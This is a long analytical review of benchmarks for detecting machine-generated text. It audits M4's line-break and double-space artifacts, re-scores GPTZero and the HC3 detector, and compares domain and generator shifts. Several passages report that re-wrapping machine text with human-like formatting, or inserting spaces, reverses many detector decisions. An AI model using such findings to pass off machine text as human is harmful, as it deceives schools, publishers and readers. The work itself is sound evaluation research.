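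Researchers still use these datasets to test new detectors. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) uses the 2024 test set as one of its four outside tests. The other three use the 2025 contest's validation data, which comes from the same sources as its training data, rather than the hidden test set, on which the baseline did much worse. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tests on 78,766 English texts from M4, of which 66,183 are machine-generated. Labeling every text in that set "machine" would give an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.91.

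## Audits of the texts: what can be learned without reading the words

In M4, a RoBERTa classifier trained on arXiv abstracts correctly labelled every test abstract written by ChatGPT or a person. It may have learned how ChatGPT writes, or it may have relied on a difference between the two sets of abstracts that has nothing to do with writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) tested the second possibility in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* by training a classifier that ignores which words a text contains. Voznyuk works for Advacheck, whose team won the English track of the 2025 contest.

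### A classifier that ignores the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy audited ten sets of English scientific texts. Six are the arXiv abstracts and peer reviews in M4 and the two contests that grew out of it. The other four are introductions to research papers (IDMGSP), abstracts in computer science and in physics (two parts of GPABench2), and more computer science abstracts (CHEAT). They kept only machine texts written from a title or prompt and left out rewordings of human text.

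Their classifier, the surface probe, is a logistic regression, which adds up 27 weighted measurements of a text and turns the sum into a probability. Most of the measurements are lengths of texts, sentences and words, or rates of punctuation marks, digits and capitals. The four formatting measurements are the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

The table gives the probe's macro-F1 before and after Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the texts by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. The fourth column gives the AUROC of the four formatting features alone. The last gives the macro-F1 of a comparison classifier that does use the words, counting single words and word pairs.

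| Texts | Probe | Probe, normalised | Formatting only (AUROC) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| 2024 contest, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| 2025 contest, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| 2024 contest, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| 2025 contest, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
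| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On M4's arXiv abstracts, the probe is almost always right, and the four formatting features alone rank nearly every abstract correctly. Normalising the text cuts the probe's score by a quarter there but barely changes it on the seven sets that aren't from arXiv. Length alone is a weak predictor in most sets, but it reaches an AUROC of about 0.78 on IDMGSP and M4's peer reviews.

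### Line breaks left over from the source files

M4's human and machine-generated abstracts differ in their line breaks. The human abstracts come from a copy of arXiv's records on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and keep the line breaks of those records. Their median line is 76 characters long, which fits the old convention of 80 characters to a line. The machine-generated abstracts are unbroken blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters.

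Every human abstract in M4 also contains a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine abstracts. A rule that labels abstracts with a double space as human and the rest as machine-generated is therefore right about 99% of the time. The double spaces must come from the file format, since thousands of scientists wouldn't all share a typing habit.

The problem carried over to the 2024 contest, where all the human abstracts contain double spaces, compared with 2.0% of the machine ones. In the 2025 data, double spaces no longer separate the classes, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still contain line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones. Liu and colleagues had avoided this in ArguGPT by giving both classes the same spacing and line breaks.

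The audit also found that the M4 release stores each human arXiv abstract five times, once for each generator. A random split can then put copies of one abstract in both the training and the test set. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies on the same side of the split, average scores over the ten sets fell by only 0.005 to 0.006.

### Re-wrapping a text without changing a word

The probe shows that the texts contain a shortcut, but a detector might not use it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine texts and checked how detectors responded. They call the altered texts format counterfactuals and make them in five steps.

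1. Measure how the human and the machine texts in a set are formatted, including their line lengths and how often a double space follows a sentence.
2. Take a machine text and strip its formatting down to single spaces and plain punctuation.
3. Add line breaks, double spaces and the rest back at the rates measured in the human texts. A program checks that every letter and digit is unchanged.
4. Make another copy with formatting at the rates measured in the machine texts. This copy is the placebo, since it undergoes the same kind of edit without coming to look more human.
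5. Run the detector on both copies. Among the machine texts that it originally caught, find the share that it now labels human, and subtract the same share for the placebo.

The HC3 detector, for example, correctly flagged 183 of 500 machine-generated abstracts from M4. Giving those abstracts human formatting reversed about 106 more of these decisions than the placebo did, or 58% of the 183.

This measure covers only texts that the detector caught, and a weak detector may catch an unusual selection. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer the average drop in the detector's machine score over all 500 machine texts, again minus the drop for the placebo. Their abstract says that re-wrapping reverses 20–27% of a detector's correct decisions, but those figures match the drop in score (0.20 to 0.27). The share of decisions reversed was 42–58%.

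They tested the HC3 detector, OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, and RADAR, three public detectors that were not trained on these sets. RADAR's developers trained it against a program that rewords machine text to escape detection.

| Detector | Recall, arXiv sets | Decisions reversed, arXiv sets | Drop in score, arXiv sets | Drop in score, IDMGSP | Drop in score, CHEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 37.6% | 48.5% | 0.225 | −0.171 | −0.010 |
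| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 43.7% | 30.7% | 0.132 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RADAR | 27.4% | 11.5% | −0.004 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

The HC3 detector depends on formatting the most, and OpenAI's detector depends on it less. RADAR's average score hardly changed, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it doesn't depend on formatting at all, but about one in nine of its correct decisions on arXiv abstracts did change.

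IDMGSP serves as a control because its cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones. If the arXiv result came only from weak detectors catching an odd selection of texts, the effect should still be positive on IDMGSP. For the HC3 detector it was negative. Machine formatting, which here included line breaks, reversed 41.8% of its correct decisions, while human formatting reversed 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the two classes have the same formatting, little changed. These results are strong evidence that the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human writer.

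Line breaks can hide machine text from these detectors, but a lack of line breaks rarely makes them mislabel human text. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine formatting to human texts that the detectors had labelled correctly, at most 2% of the decisions changed.

### Some detectors cannot see a line break

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens before a language model processes it. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa-v3's SentencePiece tokenizer drops them, so the model receives the same input for an abstract and its normalised copy. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on each arXiv set and tested them on texts from the same set.

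| Texts | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| 2024 contest, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| 2025 contest, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa matches or beats the probe, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the probe beat every detector on the arXiv sets is true only of the other detectors. DeBERTa scores about the same as the probe does after normalisation. A ranking of detectors on these texts could therefore depend on a tokenizer design choice unrelated to recognising machine writing.

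But the tokenizer can't explain all of DeBERTa's low score. Counting words gets 0.917 on M4's abstracts without using line breaks. XLM-R, the multilingual model that Wang and colleagues used, also has a SentencePiece tokenizer, yet it scored 100% on M4's human and ChatGPT abstracts. When they cut each abstract to its first 125 characters, about 20 words, it still scored 94.5%. Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might outperform their DeBERTa. M4's abstracts thus seem to contain two separate clues to their source, the wording and the line breaks, and RoBERTa had access to both.

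### Cleaning the texts before training

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on each arXiv set and tested it on the four collections outside the M4 family. Its macro-F1 was 0.333 in every test, so it gave every text in a collection the same label.

Normalising the texts before training raised the average to 0.652. That is a large gain from a useless starting point, but the score is still poor. The version trained on M4's abstracts gained only 0.197, reaching about 0.53, which is barely above chance. Without the line breaks, RoBERTa learned something about wording, but little of it carried over to other collections.

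Averaged over all ten training sets, normalising the texts lowered RoBERTa's in-distribution score from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised its out-of-distribution score from 0.662 to 0.692. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report that the gap between the two shrank by a third. Most of the reduction came from the lower in-distribution score, so normalising did more to correct an inflated result than to improve the detector.

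A subtler remedy, giving less weight to training texts that the surface probe already classified with confidence, also failed. The probe was confident and right about nearly all the arXiv abstracts, so RoBERTa had almost nothing left to learn from and sometimes gave every text the same label.

They advise builders to normalise human texts before release and to publish a surface-probe score with every dataset. *SV-Detect* (2026) includes a similar check, a simple logistic regression used as a baseline for the paper's own detector. Its features include long dashes, bold type and words such as "Moreover", so it doesn't test formatting alone.

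### M4's own check for artifacts

Wang and colleagues wrote in M4 that repeated line breaks and bullet points in machine texts could help a detector and keep it from learning more general signals. They checked their in-distribution detectors with LIME, a method that explains a single decision by making many copies of a text with different words deleted, recording the detector's output for each copy, and estimating how much each word mattered. They concluded that the detectors "did not overfit to MGT [machine-generated text] artifacts" and relied on the distribution of words.

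LIME was the wrong tool for finding this artifact because its standard form for text only deletes words, so it can't assign any importance to a line break or a double space. There are also only three published examples, all from the Reddit data with ChatGPT as the generator and none from arXiv. They may well be accurate for Reddit, where nobody has reported wrapped lines.

M4's detailed results hint at the problem. A support vector machine given only measures of style, such as counts of characters, punctuation and sentences, classified the human and ChatGPT abstracts with 100% accuracy. The RoBERTa trained on arXiv abstracts by davinci-003 flagged about 90% of the human texts from Wikipedia and Reddit, which would be expected if it classified any text without wrapped lines as machine-generated. Yet the version trained on ChatGPT's abstracts scored 95.9% on Reddit, so it can't have relied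 on line breaks alone. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran the format counterfactual on M4's original detectors, a test that would show how much of the detectors' scores came from formatting.

### Clean formatting and a telltale vocabulary

Detection can be easy even without the formatting artifact. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, the human and machine texts are formatted alike, and classifying them by formatting alone does little better than chance. Yet counting words separates them almost perfectly, with a macro-F1 of 0.992 to 0.999. Average word length also differs between the classes, and cleaning can't remove this difference without rewriting the text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider it a real difference in style.

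The difference is real, though perhaps narrow. ChatGPT is the only generator in both collections, and each set covers a single kind of writing in one or two fields. A classifier could score 0.99 by learning which words ChatGPT uses most often in abstracts, and those words may not help it detect text from another model.

The audit also covers only English scientific writing, and six of its ten sets belong to one family. Across the ten sets, the HC3 detector relied more heavily on formatting where the probe score was high (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). But detectors trained on sets with high probe scores showed no clear tendency to lose more performance when moved to another set (a correlation of −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten sets). Clean formatting therefore doesn't guarantee that detectors trained on a benchmark will transfer well, and detectors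 trained on a benchmark that is easy to game may not transfer unusually badly.

### Artifacts outside scientific writing

Formatting may matter less in other kinds of writing. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million machine texts in eight domains, from news to poetry. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, Dugan's team found numbered lists in the generated recipes and regular line breaks, but estimated that these had only a small effect on detection.

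They also tested the effect of adding spaces between characters. Adding them at a small share of the possible places cut recall, at a false positive rate of 5%, from 56.7% to 40.1% for the larger of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors and from 70.9% to 66.1% for RADAR. GPTZero lost 0.3 points. The GPT-2 detector also lost more than RADAR in the re-wrapping test, but a space inside a word changes more than the layout, because it breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces.

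Length is another artifact that varies between collections. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) compared the lengths of texts in 18 sets and tested detectors on 1,000 texts from each. They trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, separately for every set, and ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker variant of DetectGPT, only on the English sets. The lengths below are medians, apparently in characters, and the scores are F1.

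| Collection | Machine length | Human length | mDeBERTa, trained on the collection | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 1,012 | 422 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.972 |
| MGTBench | 1,226 | 2,912 | 0.961 | 0.364 | 0.447 |
| M4 | 1,454 | 1,697 | 0.987 | 0.871 | 0.881 |

ChatGPT's answers in HC3 are more than twice as long as the human ones, while MGTBench's machine texts are less than half as long as its human ones, even though He and colleagues asked for matching lengths. A detector that learned from HC3 to label long texts as machine-generated would be wrong on MGTBench most of the time.

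The two detectors with no training on the collection scored below 0.667 on MGTBench, which is what flagging every text would score. Gritsai and colleagues suspect that Binoculars isn't robust, because its developers had reported near-perfect scores. However, Gritsai and colleagues ran it with a small scoring model of about one billion parameters, which may partly explain its low score.

Gritsai and colleagues also proposed three ways to compare the classes without training a detector:

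- **Synonyms.** They replaced about 70% of the words in each text with synonyms and measured how far this moved the text's embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents it. Machine and human texts should move about equally far.
- **Shuffling.** They reordered the sentences and compared the movements in the same way.
- **Intrinsic dimension.** They treated the embeddings of a text's tokens as a cloud of points and estimated how many dimensions the cloud fills. Earlier work had found lower values for machine text.

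On the synonym test, where zero means no difference, HC3 scored 0.264, M4 0.107 and MGTBench 0.031. The audit's conclusion is that every collection fails at least one check, so none can be trusted to evaluate detectors. This is too strong, because the audit has no threshold for failing.

The third check also has a flaw in its formula. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which depends on the order in which the two are compared. The score is

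|D(human‖machine) − D(machine‖human)|

and a low value is supposed to mean that the classes are alike. But two bell curves of equal width have the same divergence in both directions, however far apart they are, so they would score a perfect zero. Nor do any of the three checks look at line breaks, the cue that Voznyuk and Grabovoy later found in M4.

### What classifiers learn from two contests

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, asked which features a detector relies on. They measured 38 features of each text, such as sentence length, grammatical mistakes and the variety of parts of speech, and kept the 30 most useful. They trained four standard classifiers on data from the 2025 COLING contest and four on data from PAN CLEF 2025, another detection contest, whose human texts include much fiction. To see which features each classifier used,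 they applied SHAP, a method that divides each decision among the features that contributed to it.

The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN CLEF. On COLING, the number of paragraphs mattered most, followed by how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Pudasaini and colleagues call the paragraph count a formatting artifact, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy's findings suggest where it comes from. The count includes every non-empty stretch between line breaks. The human texts that the classifier labelled correctly had medians of 17 such "paragraphs" and 212 words, or about 12 words per paragraph. That is roughly one line of 76 characters, so the classifier was probably counting wrapped lines.

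The classifier often mistook human texts without those lines for machine-generated ones. It flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the sample (74%), and the median "paragraph" count of the flagged ones was 1. Its F1 of 0.80 was only slightly above the 0.77 it would have scored by flagging every text. Pudasaini and colleagues rank it seventh in the contest, but the contest used macro-F1, and their error counts give a macro-F1 of only about 0.61.

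They also tested the classifiers from each contest on the other contest's data. The best PAN CLEF classifier's F1 fell from 0.973 to 0.766 on COLING, about the score it would get by labeling every text machine-generated. They take this as evidence that detectors learn the characteristics of a dataset rather than signs of machine authorship.

Part of the fall may be unrelated to language, because a classifier can fail when a feature is computed differently on two sets. The paper defines the variety of parts of speech as an entropy and reports averages of about 2 for PAN CLEF and 12 for COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would need at least 4,096 different parts of speech, and the software used has a few dozen. This feature, which mattered most on PAN CLEF, was therefore almost certainly computed differently on the two sets. The finding about paragraph count doesn't have this problem because it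 comes from COLING alone.

Two of the classifiers were also tested on texts by three models newer than their training data. The PAN CLEF classifier missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but less than 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The COLING classifier missed about 3% of GPT-5.2's and DeepSeek's texts and 18% of Gemini's. This test included no human texts, and a classifier that flags three quarters of human writing should also catch most machine writing.

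Language models also cite formatting when researchers use them as detectors. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), the models repeatedly pointed to regular or formulaic organisation when they judged a text machine-written. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, called one GPT-3.5 text "highly structured and formulaic" and labelled it machine-written, but DeepSeek-V3 cited a "detailed and structured approach" as a reason to label another GPT-3.5 text human.

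## The same detectors and questions across the three suites

ArguGPT, MGTBench and M4 use different texts, but their builders tested some of the same detectors and asked several of the same questions. The answers often look contradictory. Converting the scores to one scale removes some of the contradictions, but a few remain.

### GPTZero

GPTZero is the only detector that all three groups tested. Its scores on machine text run from nearly perfect to zero.

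| Suite and machine texts | Measure | Score | Texts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguGPT, test essays by five GPT models | Accuracy | 96.86% | 700, half of them human |
| ArguGPT, new essays by gpt-3.5-turbo | Recall | 94% | 100 |
| ArguGPT, new essays by GPT-4 | Recall | 32% | 100 |
| ArguGPT, new essays by claude-instant | Recall | 11% | 100 |
| MGTBench, ChatGPT's essays | F1 | 0.980 | about 50, half of them human |
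| MGTBench, Claude's essays | F1 | 0.870 | about 50, half of them human |
| M4, davinci-003's peer reviews | Recall | 96.2% | 500 |
| M4, ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts | Recall | 26.2% | 500 |
| M4, BLOOMz's WikiHow guides | Recall | 0.0% | 500 |

The difference in measures explains little of the spread. ArguGPT's accuracy of 96.86% combines a recall of 95.4% with a false positive rate of 1.7%. M4 reports recall and F1, which together give the false positive rate. That rate is close to zero on Wikipedia articles, abstracts and peer reviews, 2% to 6% on Reddit answers and 7% to 15% on WikiHow guides. GPTZero therefore missed three quarters of ChatGPT's abstracts while flagging almost no human ones. A lower cut-off might have caught more of them, but recall and F1 at one cut-off can't show how many.

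The three suites may use different cut-offs for GPTZero. ArguGPT counted a text as machine-written when GPTZero gave it a probability above 0.65, as the company's documentation advised. M4 used the product "without any adaptation", and MGTBench used its confidence score, but neither paper gives a cut-off. The version of GPTZero also changed. Customers can only use the latest one, so ArguGPT's original test essays went through one version and its new essays through that of 12 June 2023. MGTBench's scores were published in January 2024.

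Neither difference explains the low figures within ArguGPT, because all 500 new machine essays went through the same version with the same cut-off. GPTZero caught 94% of gpt-3.5-turbo's essays and 32% of GPT-4's. Both models were given the same 50 prompts and produced essays of the same length, about 440 words. Only the generator differed, so it must account for the drop.

M4 isolates the effect of the domain just as clearly. With ChatGPT as the generator, GPTZero's recall was 87.2% on Wikipedia articles, 86.4% on Reddit answers, 70.8% on peer reviews, 49.4% on WikiHow guides and 26.2% on arXiv abstracts. Each figure is based on 500 texts, so the margin of error is only about four points. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPTZero was trained on ChatGPT's output and on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. They also say it did best on Wikipedia, but its average recall across the five generators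 was higher on peer reviews (55%) than on Wikipedia (48%).

### What 25 pairs of texts can show

He and colleagues ran GPTZero on only an eighth of their test texts, to stay roughly within the monthly word limit of a $49.99 subscription. That leaves about 25 human and 25 machine texts per test. The published scores fit that number. If GPTZero caught t of 25 machine texts and wrongly flagged h of 25 human ones, its F1 score is

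F1 = 2t / (t + 25 + h)

For Claude's essays, the only whole numbers that give 0.870 are t = 20 and h = 1 (40/46). A score of 0.980 means one error in 50 texts. Each of GPTZero's 18 scores in MGTBench matches at least one such pair of whole numbers.

GPTZero's recall on Claude's essays was therefore 20 out of 25, or 80%. The 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 61% to 91%. I use this interval because the simpler rule of two standard errors on either side works badly for small samples and for shares near 100%. With the uncertainty about false alarms included, the F1 score could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.97. For ChatGPT's essays, with one error in 50, the Wilson interval for accuracy runs from about 90% to 99.6%.

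The two intervals overlap, so the gap between 0.980 and 0.870 may be due to chance. If GPTZero were equally accurate on both generators, a split at least as uneven as one error against six would still occur about one time in nine. Across the three datasets combined, however, GPTZero's scores imply 5 errors in 150 texts for ChatGPT and at least 24 in 150 for Claude, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

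In both MGTBench and ArguGPT, GPTZero detected Claude's text less often than ChatGPT's. Its results on ChatGPT's essays were similar, with 94 out of 100 caught in ArguGPT and 24 or 25 out of 25 in MGTBench. Its results on Claude's essays differed much more. It caught 11 out of 100 in ArguGPT, with an interval of 6% to 19%, far below the interval of 61% to 91% in MGTBench.

That conflict is real, and other evidence supports MGTBench's figure for its own texts. Verma and colleagues, who collected the Claude texts that MGTBench reuses, also ran GPTZero on Claude's output and got an F1 of 0.756. They adjusted the cut-off as they did for DetectGPT, which makes recall equal to F1, so GPTZero caught about 76% of the Claude texts. MGTBench's scores imply a similar share, about 53 of 75, or 71%. ArguGPT used claude-instant through its web page, with different prompts, a different kind of essay and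 probably a different version of GPTZero. Nobody has published a test that separates these possible causes of the conflict.

Changes to GPTZero probably matter too. On ChatGPT's essays from the same collection, Verma and colleagues got an F1 of 0.839, compared with MGTBench's 0.980. If GPTZero's true accuracy had been 83.9%, it would have made at most one error in 50 texts only about once in 600 tries. Verma and colleagues had also adjusted the cut-off using the true shares, which normally helps a detector. The most likely explanation is that the company improved its product between the two tests.

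### The HC3 detector

The HC3 detector appears in ArguGPT and MGTBench. It is a fixed file that anyone can download, so a change of version can't explain any differences in its scores. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.86% on their test essays. He and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Generator | Essays | Stories | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.968 |
| ChatGPT | 0.742 | 0.352 | 0.931 |
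| Claude | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

The ArguGPT figure converts to an F1 of about 0.90, since the detector caught 94.0% of the machine essays and flagged 14.3% of the human ones. This is much higher than MGTBench's 0.742 on ChatGPT's essays, but the machine essays in ArguGPT's test came from five GPT models, not only ChatGPT. On ArguGPT's new essays by gpt-3.5-turbo, the detector's recall was 80%. That is consistent with MGTBench's result, since an F1 of 0.742 on a balanced test is possible with any recall of 59% or more.

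The story score of 0.352 is a real failure, since it means the detector caught between 21% and 43% of ChatGPT's stories. The generator and the detector stayed the same, so the difference came from the kind of text. The answers the detector trained on are presumably more like news reports than fiction. Formatting may also contribute, because this detector relies on line breaks.

He and colleagues suggest that the detector does better on models of the GPT family, among which they count ChatGLM, because it was trained on ChatGPT's answers. But ChatGLM is a Chinese model with a different architecture, and the detector did better on its texts than on ChatGPT's in all three datasets. Log-Likelihood, which was not trained on ChatGPT's answers, also did best on ChatGLM's texts in all three. ChatGLM's writing may simply be very predictable, which would make it easy for almost any detector to catch.

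The HC3 detector missed most of Claude's essays in both MGTBench and ArguGPT. In MGTBench, its F1 on them was 0.057, which means it caught at most 6%. In ArguGPT, it caught 30% of claude-instant's essays and 15% of GPT-4's.

Its false alarms also depend on the writers. It flagged 50 of the 350 human essays in ArguGPT's test set (14%) but only 1% of the 500 new essays by Chinese learners. The test set also includes TOEFL essays and GRE sample answers, which the new set does not. When it judged single sentences from the new essays, it wrongly flagged 39%.

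### Short texts

GPTZero's worst scores in MGTBench were on texts by StableLM and Dolly, two small open models. For example, it detected 2 of 25 stories by StableLM. MGTBench attributes the low scores to length, because those models often wrote far less than the prompt asked for, and GPTZero's makers warn that it works less well on short texts.

To test how text length affects detection, He and colleagues trained each detector on full essays and then cut the test essays to their first 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 words. On ChatGLM's essays, the F1 score of the Entropy detector rose from 0.150 at 10 words to 0.809 at 200. On Claude's essays, Log-Likelihood reached 0.800 at 200 words, compared with 0.834 on the full texts. He and colleagues conclude that 200 words are usually enough.

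Wang and colleagues cut their arXiv abstracts to the first 1,000, 500, 250 or 125 characters and trained a new XLM-R detector for each length. They got much better results on very short texts.

| Length of abstract | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.0% | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 characters | 98.9% | 100.0% | 2.2% |
| 500 characters | 96.8% | 99.8% | 6.1% |
| 250 characters | 96.4% | 98.6% | 5.8% |
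| 125 characters | 94.5% | 96.8% | 7.8% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. At 125 characters, or about 20 words, the detector still caught nearly all of ChatGPT's abstracts, but it flagged four times as many human abstracts as at full length.

M4's experiment measures how much evidence a short text contains when the detector was trained on texts of that length, while MGTBench's measures how well a detector set up for essays works on fragments. An F1 of 0.150 means that Entropy caught at most 16% of the machine-written ten-word openings, probably because its cut-off was wrong for them. The scoring model has almost no context at the start of any text, so its uncertainty is high whoever wrote the words, and a cut-off from full essays then labels most openings human.

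ArguGPT makes both comparisons on the same texts, which separates the effect of mismatched length from the lack of evidence in short texts. When RoBERTa was trained only on essays, its accuracy was 49.7 points lower on single sentences than on whole essays. Training on sentences recovered 44.1 of those points, so the mismatch in length caused nearly nine tenths of the loss. The support vector machine lost 23.0 points and recovered only 8.9. It counts function words, and its larger problem is that a single sentence has too few of them to provide enough evidence.

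GPTZero shows the opposite pattern in ArguGPT. It detected 32% of GPT-4's essays, 50% of the paragraphs and 56% of the sentences. GPTZero scores each sentence along with the whole essay, so its sentence scores may draw on the surrounding text. If so, they would not be directly comparable with RoBERTa's.

Later work agrees that detectors do worse when they are trained and tested on texts of different lengths, and that matching the lengths mostly fixes this. Verma and colleagues trained their detector, Ghostbuster, on full documents and tested it on trimmed ones. They advise against relying on it below 100 tokens and found little gain above 500. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DetectRL-X*, compared detectors at 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens in eight languages. Their best detector, a trained mDeBERTa, had a macro-F1 of 96% on the shortest texts and nearly 100% on the longest. When it also had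 to recognise human texts that a language model had revised, the range was 66% to 97%. Short texts are thus a bigger problem when a detector must identify how a text was made, not just whether a machine wrote it.

### A new generator or a new domain

The three papers draw different conclusions about whether a detector is hurt more by a new generator or by a new genre or dataset. ArguGPT suggests that moving to a different generator "might be more difficult" than moving to a different genre. MGTBench reports that it depends on the detector, with likelihood-based ones coping better with new generators and trained ones with new datasets. M4 finds both changes hard and doesn't rank them.

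Liu and colleagues base their claim on the HC3 detector. It was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions, yet it detected 80% of the new essays by gpt-3.5-turbo. The new genre reduced its recall fairly little, while its recall fell to 15% on essays by GPT-4 and 30% on those by claude-instant. But this is one detector and one change of genre. In MGTBench the same detector missed most of ChatGPT's stories, so a different change of genre reduced its recall about as much as a new generator did. The results for Liu and colleagues' own RoBERTa detector don't support the claim either, since its recall fell by only 2.7 points on the new set of machine essays.

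MGTBench's published figures for new generators come from the essay dataset, though it reports similar trends on the others. On essays, one Log-Likelihood cut-off suits all six generators. On Reuters, Log-Likelihood scored only 0.381 on Dolly's articles even with a cut-off fitted to them, so it could hardly transfer well to Dolly from another generator.

M4 has the most data on the question because it tested its five trainable detectors on both new domains and new generators. The table shows their accuracy averaged over each set of tests. The last column leaves out every pair that involves BLOOMz.

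| Detector | New domain | New generator | New generator, without BLOOMz |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.8% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Style features | 67.8% | 76.4% | 88.4% |
| GLTR features | 78.4% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| ELECTRA | 74.0% | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| NELA features | 67.6% | 60.5% | 69.7% |

With all the generators included, a new domain was harder for RoBERTa and the style features, a new generator was harder for ELECTRA and the NELA features, and the GLTR features did equally well on both. Without BLOOMz, a new generator was never the harder change, though the two were nearly equal for ELECTRA. The columns aren't perfectly matched, because the first covers five domains and the other two cover only arXiv and Wikipedia. But the effect of removing BLOOMz is large enough to change which of the two is harder.

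GPTZero's results in M4 show the same thing. An analysis of variance, which divides the spread in a table between its rows and its columns, attributes 51% of the variation in GPTZero's 25 recall figures to the generator and 26% to the domain. Without BLOOMz, the shares are 27% and 46%. Generators can therefore appear to matter most in a study that includes one very unusual generator, and domains in a study of similar chatbots.

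Wu and colleagues' study is of the second kind. Their four generators (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max) are all commercial chat models. Their trained XLM-R had a macro-F1 of 99.95 on familiar texts, 99.19 on texts by a new generator and 94.76 on texts from a new domain. With the cut-off set for a false positive rate of 1%, it scored 99.10 on the new generator and 84.99 on the new domain, so the new domain lowered the score much more at the low false positive rate that a school or publisher would want. The likelihood-based detectors lost little from either change, but they were already weak on familiar texts, where Binoculars, for instance, scored 75.87.

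*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) also reports that detectors lose the most accuracy when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Detectors trained on research abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news. The generator mattered in one case, where detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar, two open models, did poorly on text from Llama. The study links that failure to differences in how often the models use the past tense and the word "it".

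Baidya and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 5 to 30 points between their two corpora. Their RoBERTa detector transferred best, with an AUROC of 0.966 on HC3 after training on Mistral's answers. The generator also changes between the corpora, so this result can't settle the question.

The published evidence therefore suggests that detectors have more trouble with a new domain than with a new generator when the generators are mainstream chatbots. This is partly because, as in M4's tests, the human texts stay the same when the generator changes.

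How much accuracy a detector loses on a new domain also depends on its training domain, and the studies disagree about whether news is a good one. In MGTBench, detectors trained on the Reuters articles transferred worst and those trained on stories transferred best. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on Chinese texts, reports that news was the best training domain, with an average accuracy of 87.45% on the other domains. In the same study, a detector trained on answers to questions averaged 79.9% and fell to 61.8% on legal texts, whereas in M4 the answers from Reddit were usually the best training material.

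These findings can all be true, because each benchmark uses its own collection of "news" or "answers". He and colleagues point out that their news comes from only 50 journalists, which makes it a narrow sample. Results also depend on whether a domain is used for training or testing. In *C-HAT-Bench*, literature was the hardest domain to test on, with an average accuracy of 78.24%, but detectors trained on it averaged 85.43% on other domains. The only finding that recurs, in both M4 and the 2026 study of linguistic features, is that research writing makes poor training material.

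### Whether stronger generators are harder to detect

Many people expect detection to get harder as generators improve. M4 cites work predicting that it may become nearly impossible, and MGTBench attributes the failures of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector to the higher quality of newer machine text. ArguGPT's new essays allow a direct check, because five generators of very different strength wrote them from the same prompts. The table gives the recall of three detectors.

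| Generator | RoBERTa trained on ArguGPT | GPTZero | HC3 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.00% | 32% | 15% |
| claude-instant | 97.00% | 11% | 30% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 99.67% | 94% | 80% |
| bloomz-7b | 95.67% | 54% | 84% |
| flan-t5-11b | 92.67% | 76% | 87% |

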